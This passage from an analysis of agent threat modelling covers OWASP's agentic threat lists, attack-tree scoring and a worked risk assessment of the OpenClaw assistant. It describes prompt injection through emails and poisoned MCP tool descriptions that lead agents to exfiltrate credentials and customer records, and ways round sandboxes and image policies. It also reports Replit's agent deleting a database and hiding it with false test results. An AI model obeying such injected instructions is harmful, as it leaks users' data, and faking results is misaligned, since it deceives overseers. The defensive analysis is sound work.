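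Some of the eleven entries overlap, however. The examples under T2, T6 and T7 describe nearly the same attack, in which hostile text arrives, the copilot looks for sensitive data, and the data goes out. OWASP stresses the tool under T2, the changed goal under T6 and the reassuring summary under T7. A team that counts findings by threat ID could count this attack three times and might then add three controls when one at a shared step would have done more.

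The IDs don't show the order of steps in an attack either. Suppose a planted email changes the inbox assistant's goal (T6), and the assistant then uses its mail tool to send out tax documents (T2). If it also saves the instruction in its notes (T1), the attack can resume next week without another email. T1 then follows T6 in the first session but precedes it in the second. OWASP mentions some links between threats within individual entries. For example, one of its tool misuse scenarios starts with poisoned memory, and it places agent hijacking under both T2 and T6. The team still has to find out which links exist in its own system.

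OWASP also gives no likelihood for any threat. An agent that runs code in an isolated container and one that runs it on a company's main server both get T11, and nothing shows that the second deserves attention first. Most of the scenarios are invented, so a team can't use them to estimate how often a threat occurs.

OWASP writes that it does not "follow a specific methodology" in the document because methodologies can put off newcomers and some cover a good deal besides agents. It leaves the choice of methodology to each team and points out MAESTRO's extensions for agents. The decision path therefore helps with the second of the four usual threat-modelling questions, what can go wrong, but a team that has worked through it still has to write most of the threat model. Schneider first traces attack paths through his five zones and later attaches OWASP's threats to the individual steps.

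Five of the eleven copilot examples end in exfiltration, but it has no threat ID because it is an outcome that an attacker can reach through T2, T3 or several other threats. Prompt injection has no ID either. OWASP treats it as a means, and says that T6 extends the prompt-injection entry in its list for language-model applications. An analyst labelling EchoLeak will therefore find no ID that exactly matches the injected email at the start or the leaked data at the end. It is better to describe the entry point and the harm in words and use the IDs for the steps between them.

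### The Top 10 for Agentic Applications

On 9 December 2025, OWASP (2025) published the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a separate list of what it considers the most critical risks to agents. Its codes run from ASI01 to ASI10, after the Agentic Security Initiative. The longer list is for finding threats, while the Top 10 is for deciding what to deal with first and explaining it to others. Auditors can also use the codes, because in May 2026 OWASP published a crosswalk between them and AIUC-1, an audit standard for agents.

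*Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a slide deck by the co-lead of both the initiative and the Top 10, lists a mapping to the older threat list among the Top 10's goals. The matches in the last column below are unofficial and come from comparing the definitions. An official OWASP mapping should take precedence wherever the two differ.

| Code and name | Meaning | Nearest threat IDs (unofficial) |
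|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Injected or poisoned content redirects the agent's goals | T6 |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse & Exploitation | The agent uses legitimate tools in harmful ways | T2 |
| ASI03 Identity & Privilege Abuse | Inherited or delegated authority lets someone do what he should not | T3, T9, part of T14 |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Tampered tools, prompts, models or outside agents change what the agent does | T17, part of T16 |
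| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent generates or runs unsafe code | T11 |
| ASI06 Memory & Context Poisoning | False content in memory, document stores or the context affects later steps | T1 |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Attackers forge, alter or replay messages between agents | T12, T16 |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One fault spreads through connected agents and does more harm at each step | Part of T5 |
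| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | People approve something harmful because they trust what the agent tells them | T15 |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | A compromised or misaligned agent acts against its purpose | T13, T7 |

T4, T8 and T10 have no clear counterpart in the Top 10. Such gaps are reasonable in a list of priorities, but a team that relied on the Top 10 alone could overlook logging until it had to investigate an incident. Even the good matches differ in scope. ASI06 expressly covers document stores used for retrieval, which the older list mostly leaves to another guide. ASI08 covers any fault that spreads, while T5 covers only false information.

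The boundary between ASI02 and ASI03 resembles the one between T2 and T3. In an example from Sotiropoulos, a coding assistant holds a powerful access token for GitHub, the code-hosting service. During a handover, the token leaks to another agent that was supposed to have fewer rights. An attacker then sends that agent a request, and it uses the token to make a private repository public. The case falls under ASI03 because the main failure is the token leak, although the second agent also misuses a tool.

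The two lists can classify the same incident differently. An attacker put a destructive prompt into the repository of Amazon's coding agent, Q, and Amazon unknowingly shipped it to developers in an update. The prompt did not work as intended. Replit's coding agent deleted a real database and covered up the failure with false test results. OWASP places both incidents under supply chain compromise (T17). In the post announcing the Top 10, Sotiropoulos and colleagues place Amazon Q under tool misuse (ASI02) and Replit under rogue agents (ASI10).

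Both labels make sense for Amazon Q. The agent's instructions were already poisoned when it received them, and if they had worked, the agent would have used its own tools against the developer's machine. T17 fits the Replit case poorly, since OWASP's account includes neither an attacker nor a compromised component. Software that automatically translated T17 into ASI04 would mislabel both incidents by that post's standard, which is a reason to assign each code from the facts of the case.

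Sotiropoulos and colleagues say that the ten risks "are not theoretical". They name an incident for six of them and none for ASI03, ASI07, ASI08 or ASI09. The incident for ASI01, EchoLeak, was a demonstration by researchers. Most of the risks have therefore been shown in at least a working attack or a real failure, but a team should not treat the order of the codes as a ranking by frequency.

Names also vary between OWASP's materials, though the codes stay the same. Sotiropoulos's slides call ASI01 "Agent Behavior Hijack" in one place and "Agent Goal Hijack" in others, and ASI06 appears as both "injection" and "poisoning".

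### Clashing numbers and other catalogues

The threat IDs are less dependable. MAESTRO's playbook reproduces OWASP's T1 to T15 and numbers its own additional threats T16 to T47, with T26 and T27 reserved. For instance, it uses T23 for the deletion of logs, an ID that doesn't exist in OWASP's list. The playbook builds on version 1.0 of that list, and OWASP has since added its own T16 and T17, so "T17" in a security report could now refer to either catalogue. The playbook includes a request to state where the extra numbers come from. Writing "OWASP T17, version 1.1" avoids the ambiguity.

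The update also covers some of the twelve neglected threats that the playbook lists separately. Attacks on software dependencies now fall under T17, and misleading tool descriptions under T16. A third threat, running up the victim's bill with expensive requests, is close to an OWASP scenario for T4 in which an attacker uses up an agent's quota and causes high costs. Others still add useful detail. For example, an agent can hide data in invisible characters within an ordinary-looking answer, and an attacker can hide the traces of an attack among thousands of legitimate-looking log entries. A team could identify both threats by thinking hard about T2 and T8, but is more likely to do so with the playbook's specific descriptions.

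Two other catalogues classify threats differently. MITRE ATLAS is a public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems, organised by the attacker's tactics, such as initial access, persistence and exfiltration, so it covers the outcome that OWASP's threat IDs leave out. OWASP recommends it for threats that are not specific to agents. ATFAA, the Advanced Threat Framework for Autonomous AI Agents, sorts threats by the agent property they exploit. Schneider lists its five domains as cognitive architecture, temporal persistence, operational execution, trust boundary violations and governance circumvention, and uses them mainly to report findings to stakeholders. A poisoned note in the inbox assistant's memory would come under persistence in ATLAS, temporal persistence in ATFAA and T1 in OWASP's list. OWASP's list is probably the easiest starting point for a team new to agents, because its six questions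 concern facts that the developers already know. ATLAS may suit a security department that already describes attacks on its other systems by tactic.

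## How an attack tree is built and scored

An attack tree shows which steps have to succeed for an attack to work, whereas a threat ID such as T2 labels only one step. The team starts with the attacker's goal, the root, and breaks it down until it reaches the leaves, the steps it won't break down further. It then calculates the value of the root from the values of the leaves.

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (not to be confused with Christian Schneider) made the method popular. Schneier (1999) presented it in *Attack Trees*, an article in a programmers' magazine, three years after applying for a patent on it. *Foundations of Attack Trees* (Mauw and Oostdijk, 2005) points to older roots in fault trees, which engineers use to break a machine's failure down into failures of its parts. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), a survey of such diagrams, redraws a threat tree by an earlier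 author, Weiss.

### AND, OR and order

In Schneier's example, an attacker can open a safe by picking the lock, cutting through the metal, learning the combination, or arranging a faulty installation that makes the safe easy to open later. Any one of these is enough, so the root is an OR node. One way to learn the combination is to eavesdrop on the owner. This works only if the attacker listens in and the owner says the combination aloud, so eavesdropping is an AND node.

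The simplest values for the leaves are "possible" and "impossible". An OR node is possible if at least one of its children is, and an AND node only if all of them are. In Schneier's illustration, this leaves two ways into the safe, cutting it open and bribing the owner. A team can score an agent's attack tree the same way before it has any numerical estimates. If the inbox assistant has no way to send data out, every attack that relies on sending data out is impossible, however many ways there are to plant an instruction.

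An ordinary AND node doesn't record the order of its children. Mauw and Oostdijk treat an attack as a collection of leaves and deliberately leave out timing and causes. Order can matter in attacks on agents. Suppose an attack needs a planted note in the assistant's memory and a session that retrieves it. An ordinary AND node allows the retrieval to come first, when there is nothing to retrieve. A sequential AND node, or SAND, requires its children to succeed in order. Not every tool supports SAND. Gerritse had to add it to an existing web application for the bachelor's thesis *From Attack Trees to Attack Graphs* (2026).

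An analyst can also use a finished tree to list complete attacks. A minimal attack set is a group of leaves that together reach the root, but only if none is missing. Mauw and Oostdijk derive the list with two rewriting rules. If an AND node has another AND node as a child, the analyst merges them. If an AND node has an OR node as a child, the analyst copies the attack once for each alternative. Their example, a tree of ways to get a free lunch, reduces to six attacks, including ordering a meal and leaving through the bathroom window.

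The list can contain attacks with unnecessary steps, so the analyst then removes any attack that includes all the steps of a shorter one. For example, if stealing a key is enough to get in, stealing a key and bribing the guard is not a minimal attack set.

These lists are useful when two analysts have drawn the same system differently. Mauw and Oostdijk regard the grouping of steps as merely a result of how an analyst chose to model the attacks, so the analysts can compare their lists instead of their drawings.

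### Naming the attacker, the goal and the impact

According to Schneider, the root is the hard part of the tree. A vague root, such as "attacker compromises the agent", leads to steps that are just as vague three levels down. He adapts a sentence that product teams use to describe what a customer wants, and writes it for an attacker: "As a [kind of person], I want to [goal], so that [impact]." For the inbox assistant, it might read: "As a stranger who knows the user's address, I want her assistant to send me her tax documents, so that I can claim her refund."

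The attacker's identity shows where the path starts, the goal supplies the first level of the tree, and the team uses the impact to rank the tree against others. The identity also affects the values of the leaves. Schneier notes that a company can usually ignore bribery and blackmail if it is worried about bored graduate students, but not if it is worried about organised crime. Similarly, a stranger who can only send email has no obvious way to alter the mail tool's description, but the tool's developer could do it in a minute.

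Schneider advises teams to describe each agent as a potential adversary too, listing its privileges and the tools and data it can reach. He adapts this from Jane Cleland-Huang's "persona non grata" technique, in which designers describe an unwanted user as carefully as a welcome one. An agent can go wrong by itself or because somebody has hijacked it, and he finds that teams tend to forget the second possibility.

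The sentence works less well for accidents, since an agent that deletes the wrong records by mistake isn't trying to cause harm. Van hamme and colleagues avoid this problem by putting the harm at the root, so the same tree can include mistakes and attacks.

Schneier says to build a separate tree for each goal. Whoever builds it lists every attack they can think of, breaks each one down, and then gives the tree to someone else to extend, perhaps repeating this over several months. A leaf in one tree can be the root of another, so a team modelling an agent can get an estimate of the chance of a malicious software package from colleagues who study suppliers, without having to become expert in that too.

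### A tree for stolen developer credentials

Schneider's worked example is a programming assistant that uses MCP to reach code repositories, build systems and cloud servers. A developer adds an MCP server for a popular package manager. One of the server's tool descriptions contains a hidden instruction to send the developer's keys to an outside address whenever she asks about dependencies. The assistant reads the description while choosing a tool, sends the keys and answers her question correctly, so she notices nothing.

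The attacker in this tree is the author of the malicious server. His goal is to get the agent to send him the developer's credentials, and the impact is that he can publish code with a hidden backdoor under her name. Schneider's simplified tree has an AND node at the root with four children: the developer installs the malicious server; malicious instructions reach the agent, either in the original tool description or through a "rug pull" (a change to the tool after the developer has approved it); the server has access to stored credentials; and the agent can make network calls to the attacker's address.

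Even if all four are true, the attack could still fail because the model might ignore the instructions. The published tree has no leaf for this, so any calculation from it treats the agent's compliance as certain. The team also has nowhere to enter the benefit of model-level defences, such as training a model to resist injected instructions. Schneider labels the hidden instructions as a goal hijack in his notes on the tree, so he evidently had the step in mind. Van hamme and colleagues make the step explicit in their trees for injection attacks, where manipulating the model is a separate objective that the attacker must achieve as well as getting the data out.

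Here is the tree with the missing leaf added. The numbers are invented to show the arithmetic. Each is a residual likelihood, the judged chance that a step succeeds despite the existing controls.

- **Root (AND): the attacker obtains the developer's credentials**
  - The developer installs the attacker's MCP server: 0.1
  - Malicious instructions reach the agent (OR)
    - The tool description contains them from the start: 0.3
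    - The attacker changes the tool after approval: 0.1
  - The agent acts on the instructions (added leaf): 0.5
  - Credentials are within reach: 0.8
  - An outbound call to the attacker is possible: 0.9

The tree has two minimal attack sets:

1. Installation, poisoned description, compliance, reachable credentials, outbound call.
2. Installation, later change of the tool, compliance, reachable credentials, outbound call.

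Four of the tree's six leaves appear in both sets, so blocking any one of those four would stop both attacks, while blocking the poisoned description would stop only one.

Some of Schneider's wording needs tightening before the tree is scored. He describes the server itself as having access to the stored credentials. A malicious server with that access could copy them with its own code, without the agent's compliance. The tree above therefore assumes that the agent can reach the credentials and the server cannot, as when the server runs on somebody else's machine. If the server runs on the developer's own computer, the team should add a separate branch for ordinary malicious code, which a better-behaved model would not help to stop.

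He also describes the rug pull as the compromise of a legitimate tool, although the tree requires the developer to have installed a malicious server. Both can be true if the attacker owned the server from the start and only later made it harmful. An attack that takes over an honest developer's server belongs in another branch, where the chance of installation is probably much higher.

Finally, the root of the tree is the theft, and the impact comes after it. To publish backdoored code, the attacker needs credentials that permit it and a change that gets past code review. The calculation below gives the chance of theft, and the chance of a published backdoor would be lower.

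### Calculating the probability

The usual rules assume that the steps are independent, meaning that the success of one doesn't alter the chance of another. An AND node then multiplies the probabilities of its children. For an OR node, the analyst multiplies the chances that each child fails and subtracts the result from 1. The chance that malicious instructions reach the agent is

1 − (1 − 0.3) × (1 − 0.1) = 1 − 0.63 = 0.37

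and the root is

0.1 × 0.37 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.0133.

If the chance of an outbound call falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the root probability falls to 0.0015. With the chance still at 0.9, the root probability would double to 0.0266 without the compliance leaf.

Because the root is an AND node, dividing the probability of any of its children by some number divides the root's probability by the same number. Making outbound calls a ninth as likely makes the theft a ninth as likely. The model's probability of complying would have to fall from 0.5 to about 0.06 to have the same effect alone. Removing the poisoned description altogether lowers the root only to 0.0036, because the attacker can still change the tool later.

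The OR rule assumes that the attacker tries every alternative. An attacker who writes a malicious server could well do both, planting an instruction in the description and changing the tool later if that fails. An attacker with time for only one attempt would presumably choose the better one, and the node's value would then be 0.3 instead of 0.37.

The result also needs a unit. Suppose 0.1 is the chance that a particular developer installs such a server within a year. The root is then only about 1.3% per developer per year, but a company with 200 developers has a 93% chance of at least one theft in a year, or 26% after the restriction on outbound calls. These company figures assume that the developers' risks are independent, which isn't true if they all follow the same recommendations. Even so, leaving out the unit could cause a far larger error than any mistake in the leaves.

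Injection attacks often break the independence assumption, because one well-chosen instruction can make several steps more likely to succeed. Multiplying the probabilities is still correct for a single chain of steps if the team estimates each one assuming that all the earlier steps have succeeded. For the credentials leaf, the team estimates how likely it is that an agent that has already accepted the instruction can reach the credentials.

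Some leaves describe facts the team could check. The agent either can or can't read the credentials on a certain machine, so a probability of 0.8 expresses the team's ignorance or the share of machines where it can. Compliance involves chance, since the same model may follow an instruction on one attempt and ignore it on the next, and the team needs repeated tests to estimate it. Van hamme and colleagues use coarse grades instead of numbers, which at least makes it harder to mistake a guess for a measurement.

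### Calculating the cost

Schneier also scores trees by what an attack would cost. In the cheapest attack, the cost of an AND node is the sum of its children's costs, and the cost of an OR node is the lowest of its children's costs. The same rules work for time. With invented figures for the credential tree, an attacker might need 40 hours to get the server installed, 2 to write a poisoned description or 6 to change the tool later, 10 to find wording that the model follows, none for the credentials and 1 for the outbound call. The fastest attack uses the poisoned description and takes 40 + 2 + 10 + 0 + 1 = 53 hours.

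Removing the poisoned description raises this by only four hours, to 57. The removal also cut the calculated chance of theft by nearly three quarters, but that calculation left the chance of a later change at 0.1, as if the attacker would put no more effort into it after losing the other route. An attacker who can switch routes with four extra hours of work probably will, so the team should reconsider the remaining leaves after every change to the tree.

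In one of Schneier's examples, the cheapest way into the safe without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to the person who knows the combination. If the company raises that person's pay so that a bribe would cost $80,000, the cheapest attack becomes threatening them, at $60,000. He finds that the easiest attacks are often not the ones people worry about. Users of PGP, an email encryption program, used to argue about the length of their keys, but his tree for PGP contains much easier attacks, such as recording what the victim types.

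A team can also use values to prune a large tree. Pruning by cost is safe when the team wants only the attacks below a certain price, because additional steps can never make an attack cheaper. Pruning by probability is unsafe because several unlikely leaves can together make a branch likely. Suppose an agent reads ten kinds of outside text, each with an independent 5% chance of delivering a malicious instruction. Discarding every leaf below 10% would delete the whole branch, even though the chance that at least one of the ten succeeds is about 40%. Mauw and Oostdijk state the general condition for safe pruning, which a minimum probability doesn't meet.

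### Leaves that occur more than once

Calculating from the leaves upwards gives the wrong result when the same leaf occurs in several places. Suppose the team had drawn the credential tree with an OR node at the root and one branch for each minimal attack set. The branch with the poisoned description comes to 0.0108 and the one with the later change to 0.0036. The OR rule combines them into 0.0144, but the correct figure is still 0.0133. Installation, compliance, credentials and the outbound call each occur in both branches, and the calculation treats the copies as independent events, as if the attacker got two chances to have the server installed.

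Mauw and Oostdijk require the AND rule to distribute over the OR rule, as in *x* × (*y* + *z*) = *xy* + *xz*, so that redrawing a tree cannot change the result. Least time satisfies this condition, since adding 40 hours to the shorter of two options gives the same result as adding 40 to both and then choosing the shorter. Probability doesn't satisfy it. If a leaf with probability *x* is joined by AND to a choice between *y* and *z*, the original tree gives *xy* + *xz* − *xyz*, but the redrawn tree gives *xy* + *xz* − *x*²*yz*.

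They write that, in practice, all reasonable attributes meet their condition. This seems too generous, because the probability of success is one of the values Schneier suggests. Their own example of an attribute that does not meet it is the total cost of defending against every attack.

The error in the redrawn tree is only about 8%, but it can be much larger when an AND node joins the copies. Suppose the credentials are within reach and outbound calls are possible whenever the agent runs outside a sandbox (an isolated environment with few permissions), and neither is true inside one. If the agent runs outside a sandbox half the time, the chance that both conditions hold is 0.5, because they always occur together. The usual method multiplies 0.5 by 0.5 and gives 0.25, half the true risk.

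The remedy is to calculate the root's probability twice, once assuming the shared leaf is true and once assuming it is false, and then weight each result by the probability of that case. Outside the sandbox, the root's probability is 0.1 × 0.37 × 0.5 = 0.0185, and inside it is zero. If the two cases are equally likely, the weighted result is 0.00925. Several shared leaves require more combinations, so the calculation is better left to software.

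When an attack repeats a step, the team has to decide whether to count its cost once or every time. *Attack–Defense Trees* (Kordy, Mauw and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of an attacker who has to open three doors with the same key. The three doors count as one if the question is whether he can get in, but they count separately if the question is how long it takes. Similarly, in an agent attack with two model calls, the attacker may be able to reuse wording he has already tested, but if a person has to approve each call, he has to get past that person twice.

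### Adding the defender

An ordinary attack tree shows defences only as lower values on the leaves. Kordy and colleagues introduced attack–defence trees, in which any node may have one child of the opposite kind. An attack node can have a countermeasure beneath it, the countermeasure can have a counter-attack, and so on. In their data centre example, the defender introduces passwords and the attacker tries words from a dictionary. The defender then requires stronger passwords, and employees write them on notes that an attacker can find.

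EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, has the same structure. The countermeasure was a policy that allowed images only from approved domains, and the counter-attack was to go through an approved Microsoft service. A team that had written "image policy" on a plain attack tree might have just lowered the leaf's value. An attack–defence tree has a place beneath the policy for whatever defeats it, and seeing that place empty can lead someone to ask what could go there.

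The same notation can show the network restrictions and approval steps that a team might choose for the credential tree. Adding them makes the diagram larger, though, and a countermeasure that protects several leaves brings back the problem of repeated leaves.

### Whether people understand the trees

Advocates often describe these diagrams as intuitive. Broccia, ter Beek and colleagues (2025) ran what they describe as the first empirical test of that claim in *Evaluating the understandability and user acceptance of Attack-Defense Trees*. They ran an experiment online with 25 people and repeated it in a classroom with 49, analysing the results of 47 of them. The online group consisted of students, professors and researchers, including four security researchers. The classroom group was almost entirely computer engineering students in Florence. About four fifths of each group had never been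 taught about attack–defence trees.

After a short training session, the participants judged 24 true-or-false statements about abstract trees labelled only with letters. They answered nine yes-or-no questions about trees for three familiar crimes (attacking a bank account, opening a safe and burgling a house). They also carried out nine requests to add to or change a tree. The researchers set 60% correct as a sufficient score, following Italian academic grading.

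| Task | Online group, average correct | Classroom group, average correct |
|---|---|---|
| Judging statements about abstract trees | 78% | 81% |
| Answering questions about familiar crimes | 91% | 92% |
| Extending or changing a tree | 61% | 75% |
| Average of the three tasks | 77% | 83% |

The online group's score for changing trees was not significantly above 60%. Broccia and colleagues suspect that the online drawing editor lowered it, since some participants had complained about the editor and the classroom group worked on paper. The 60% threshold is not far above the 50% that guessing would give on questions with two possible answers, but most scores were high enough that this matters little. Both groups rated the trees as easy to use and useful. Ease of use had the highest median rating, 4.25 out of 5 online and 4.63 in the classroom.

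This is decent evidence that people with some technical education can learn to read the notation quickly. Schiele and Gadyatskaya (2025) extend this evidence to people with less technical education in *A limited technical background is sufficient for attack-defense tree acceptability*. They gave tasks to 102 participants, 49 of whom had only a limited background in computer science, and concluded that very little technical knowledge is needed. This matters for agents because the person who knows how much harm a leak would do is often not an engineer.

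Schneider cites Broccia and colleagues as evidence that practitioners accept attack–defence trees. The participants in that study came from universities and research institutes, and the researchers warn that people with practical security experience might respond differently. The study had no comparison group working from a written description, so it cannot show that a tree is better than a well-written one. The researchers also did not ask participants to assign costs or probabilities to the leaves, the part of the method that depends most on judgement.

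None of the trees involved an AI agent. Most people know the steps of a burglary and would notice if a tree left out entering the house. The missing compliance leaf in Schneider's tree is much harder to spot, and answering questions about a finished tree doesn't test whether someone would spot it. A more useful experiment for agents would be to give teams a description of a system with a known attack path, ask them to build the tree, and count how many of the necessary steps they include.

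## Tracing an attack through tools: a support email and a customer database

Van hamme and colleagues published MATRA in May 2026 with a full set of attack trees for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that runs on its owner's computer and takes instructions through ordinary chat apps. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026), a study whose researchers attacked a live copy of OpenClaw, calls it the most widely deployed personal AI agent of early 2026.

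MATRA has four stages. In the first, analysts draw the system and list its assets. In the second, they rate impacts and choose which attackers and accidents to consider. They build the attack trees in the third stage and score them with and without controls in the fourth.

### The deployment

The modelled user is a solo developer who runs an online booking platform for small businesses. She has OpenClaw on her workstation and asks it over Telegram to check the latest sign-ups, find out why a customer is getting errors, or deploy a fix to the test server. A community-written plugin lets the agent read and answer customers' support emails for her. The agent can also run shell commands, operate a browser, edit files and search its long-term memory.

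One PostgreSQL database holds all customer details, bookings and invoices. The website, the payment software and the reporting dashboard depend on it, and the agent queries it from the shell. The agent's working folder contains the product's source code, its deployment scripts and a settings file with the production database password. OpenClaw's sandbox is off, which is the default, so shell commands run directly on the workstation. Nobody confirms the agent's tool calls.

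Van hamme and colleagues invented this business but based the scenario on OpenClaw's documented features and default settings. A support inbox is an awkward fit for OpenClaw, whose security guidance is written for one trusted operator and rules out sharing an agent among people who may be hostile to one another. Here, only the developer is supposed to give the agent instructions, but any customer can send text that it will read.

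### Seven assets and nine harms

Van hamme and colleagues find seven assets in the diagram: the API credentials, the messaging accounts, the workspace files, the conversation history and memory, the agent application, the production database, and the platform's end users. The users are on the list because the agent can write to them in the developer's name, and someone who trusts the support address might well reply with a password.

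The owners' ratings of these assets lead to nine impact scenarios, eight of them with a High impact.

| Scenario | Asset | Harm | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| IS1 | Credentials | API keys leak | High |
| IS2 | Messaging accounts | The agent sends unauthorised messages to customers or contacts | High |
| IS3 | Workspace files | Source code or secrets leak | High |
| IS4 | Memory | False content gets into long-term memory | Moderate |
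| IS5 | Database | Heavy queries disrupt bookings and payments | High |
| IS6 | Database | Customer details and booking records leak | High |
| IS7 | Agent application | A changed setting weakens the security controls | High |
| IS8 | Database | Booking or invoice records become wrong | High |
| IS9 | End users | Messages from the agent trick customers into giving up information | High |

Eight of the nine impact ratings are High, so nearly all the differences between the scenarios' scores come from likelihood. No scenario on the list covers malicious changes to the workspace files, although the owners rated that harm High. An agent that can edit the source code and run the deployment scripts could put a backdoor into the product, so a team reusing the list should add this harm to it.

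Van hamme and colleagues choose four threat sources: a malicious customer with low capability, a competitor with moderate capability, an opportunistic outsider with capability between the two who plants instructions on web pages, and accidents. They consider the customer the most realistic attacker because he has a motive and a legitimate way to reach the agent.

They don't include the author of an add-on, although the deployment relies on a community plugin for its email. OpenClaw's *Collection and exfiltration (AML.TA0009, AML.TA0010)*, part of the project's threat model, rates the remaining risk of credential theft by a malicious skill as Critical. A skill is an add-on that contains instructions or code and runs with the agent's privileges. A plugin isn't the same as a skill, but its author is also worth considering as a possible attacker.

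### From the email to the leak

IS6, the leak of customer records, begins when a customer emails the support address and includes an instruction meant for the agent. When the agent processes the support mail, the message enters its context and the model follows the instruction. The agent queries the database from the shell, as it does many times a day for the developer, and sends the result to the customer.

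The tree for this scenario has an AND node at the root with two objectives beneath it, manipulating the model and getting the data out. Each objective breaks down into techniques, and each technique into vectors, the specific routes this deployment offers. Van hamme and colleagues include only vectors that the architecture allows, so a tree about corrupted records never includes a route for leaking data.

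They list the support email under manipulation as direct prompt injection because email is one of the agent's messaging channels. Most people would call it indirect, since the customer has no account on the agent and the developer asked only for help with her mail. The label doesn't affect the score. Attackers can also get in through web pages and workspace files.

An attacker can get the data out by two techniques. In tool-based exfiltration, the agent calls a tool that transmits the records, such as a shell command that contacts an outside server or the message tool that sends email. In rendered-markup exfiltration, the agent writes the records into a web address in its Telegram reply. If the address is for an image, Telegram fetches it automatically, as the browser did in EchoLeak, which sends the records to the attacker's server. Van hamme and colleagues assume that the developer has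 to click if the address is a link.

The attack also requires the agent to be able to read the records, but the tree has no branch for this step. In the default deployment the agent can read everything, so the omission doesn't change the score. However, the team has nowhere to record the benefit of a database account that hides customers' contact details or returns only one customer at a time. A third objective under the root, "the agent can read the records in bulk", would solve this. It might also lead the team to a control that is easier than blocking every route by which data could leave, because the developer's question about one customer's errors rarely requires the whole customer table.

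### Three tables and a rule

Each adversarial vector gets two grades. One is capability fit, which compares the attacker's abilities with the skill the vector requires. This grade comes from a lookup table.

| Attacker's capability | Vector needs low skill | Vector needs moderate skill | Vector needs high skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Moderate | Low |
| Moderate | High | High | Moderate |
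| High | High | High | High |

The team judges the residual likelihood, which is the chance that the vector still works despite the existing controls. It then uses another table to combine residual likelihood with capability fit, which gives the vector's likelihood.

| Capability fit | Low residual likelihood | Moderate residual likelihood | High residual likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Moderate |
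| Moderate | Low | Moderate | High |
| High | Moderate | High | High |

An objective's likelihood is the highest among its vectors, since the attacker can choose the best one. The scenario's likelihood is the lowest among its objectives, since all of them must succeed. The last table combines the scenario's likelihood with the impact.

| Overall likelihood | Low impact | Moderate impact | High impact |
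|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 (Very Low) | 2 (Low) | 3 (Moderate) |
| Moderate | 2 (Low) | 4 (Moderate) | 6 (High) |
| High | 3 (Moderate) | 6 (High) | 9 (Very High) |

Each number is a likelihood grade multiplied by an impact grade, both on a scale from 1 to 3. A fall from 9 to 3 at High impact therefore means that likelihood dropped by two grades, not that leaks become a third as frequent.

If writing an instruction into an email needs little skill, the capability fit is High even for a customer with low capability. Nothing in the default deployment stops the instruction, so the residual likelihood is High, and so is the likelihood of manipulation. By the same reasoning, the likelihood of getting the data out through the message tool is also High. The overall likelihood is the lower of the two, so it is High. The impact is High as well, which gives a risk of 9, as Van hamme and colleagues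 report.

### Adding a container

A developer would probably start by turning on the sandbox, which runs shell commands in an isolated Docker container. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* explains that the container has no network connection by default. A shell command inside it can't contact the attacker's server, so the residual likelihood of that vector falls to Low.

The risk is still 9. The message tool runs outside the container, in the gateway, which is the central process that connects the chat channels, the model and the tools. The agent can therefore read the records with a sandboxed command and then email them with the message tool. The Telegram route also still works, because Telegram does the fetching. An objective takes the grade of its best vector, so closing the shell route doesn't change the score while the message tool remains High.

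This demonstrates the method well, but it assumes that the agent can still reach the database. Van hamme and colleagues say the database must remain accessible for the tool to function. OpenClaw's default sandbox container has no network, which would normally cut the agent off from the database as well. The sandbox also hides the agent's normal workspace unless the developer grants access, and doesn't pass on the host's environment variables. If a developer turned on the sandbox and changed nothing else, the leak could well stop because the assistant no longer worked. The score of 9 fits the more likely outcome, in which the developer notices the problem and opens a route only to the database.

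She also has to choose the right sandbox mode. One of OpenClaw's modes sandboxes group chats and other secondary sessions but runs the main chat on the host, which would leave the shell route open for much of her ordinary work.

The stolen records can also leave through the browser. Van hamme and colleagues place the browser on the host, outside the container, but OpenClaw's documentation also describes running it in its own container, which protects the workstation's files. However, a browser is of little use without internet access, and with it the browser can still load an address that contains the stolen records.

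OpenClaw isn't unusual in this respect. According to Anthropic's documentation, the built-in sandbox in Claude Code, its coding agent, restricts shell commands, but file tools and MCP servers still run directly on the user's machine. On a diagram of an agent, the sandbox boundary should enclose only the tools that run inside it.

Some test results support the High grade for getting data out. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) reports that 12 of 15 exfiltration attacks succeeded against QClaw, a variant of OpenClaw, and lists email among the routes. Other routes used remote logins and lookups of internet addresses, which a container without network access should block. Fifteen cases are too few to rank the routes.

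### What a score of 3 assumes

Van hamme and colleagues reduce the risk to 3 with two controls. A recipient allow-list lets the message tool write only to approved addresses, and output sanitisation removes dangerous images and links from the agent's replies before Telegram displays them. The shell restriction must also stay in place, or the agent could send the records with a command. Neither control stops a browser from loading an arbitrary address, so a score of 3 also assumes that something else restricts the browser.

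Even with all of these in place, the published tables don't automatically give 3. At High impact, 3 requires a Low likelihood, so every way of getting the data out must be Low. But in the combination table, a vector with High capability fit and Low residual likelihood is Moderate.

| Configuration | Manipulating the model | Getting the data out | Recomputed risk | Published risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
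| Default | High | High | 9 | 9 |
| Container without outside access | High | High | 9 | 9 |
| All exits restricted, capability fit High | High | Moderate | 6 | 3 |
| All exits restricted, capability fit Moderate | High | Low | 3 | 3 |

The published 3 therefore holds if each remaining vector demands more skill than the attacker comfortably has. That means at least moderate skill for the customer with low capability and high skill for the competitor. The residual likelihood already accounts for the allow-list, so it would count the control twice to also raise the skill requirement because getting past the allow-list arguably takes more skill than emailing an open system.

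The score is also 3 if a Low residual likelihood caps the result, whatever the capability fit. The combination table contains no such cap, though one is sensible for a control that nearly always works, and Van hamme and colleagues use a similar cap for accidents. A team that applies the printed tables to an easy vector will get 6, and should record which assumption it made before comparing its score with theirs.

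### Who is on the allow-list

The grades also depend on whether the controls work against this particular attacker. The agent answers customers, so the allow-list presumably includes their addresses, and the attacker is a customer. He could inject an instruction to put the records in the agent's reply to him. A Low residual likelihood seems fair for a competitor writing from an unknown address, but much too low for this customer, the attacker whom Van hamme and colleagues consider most realistic.

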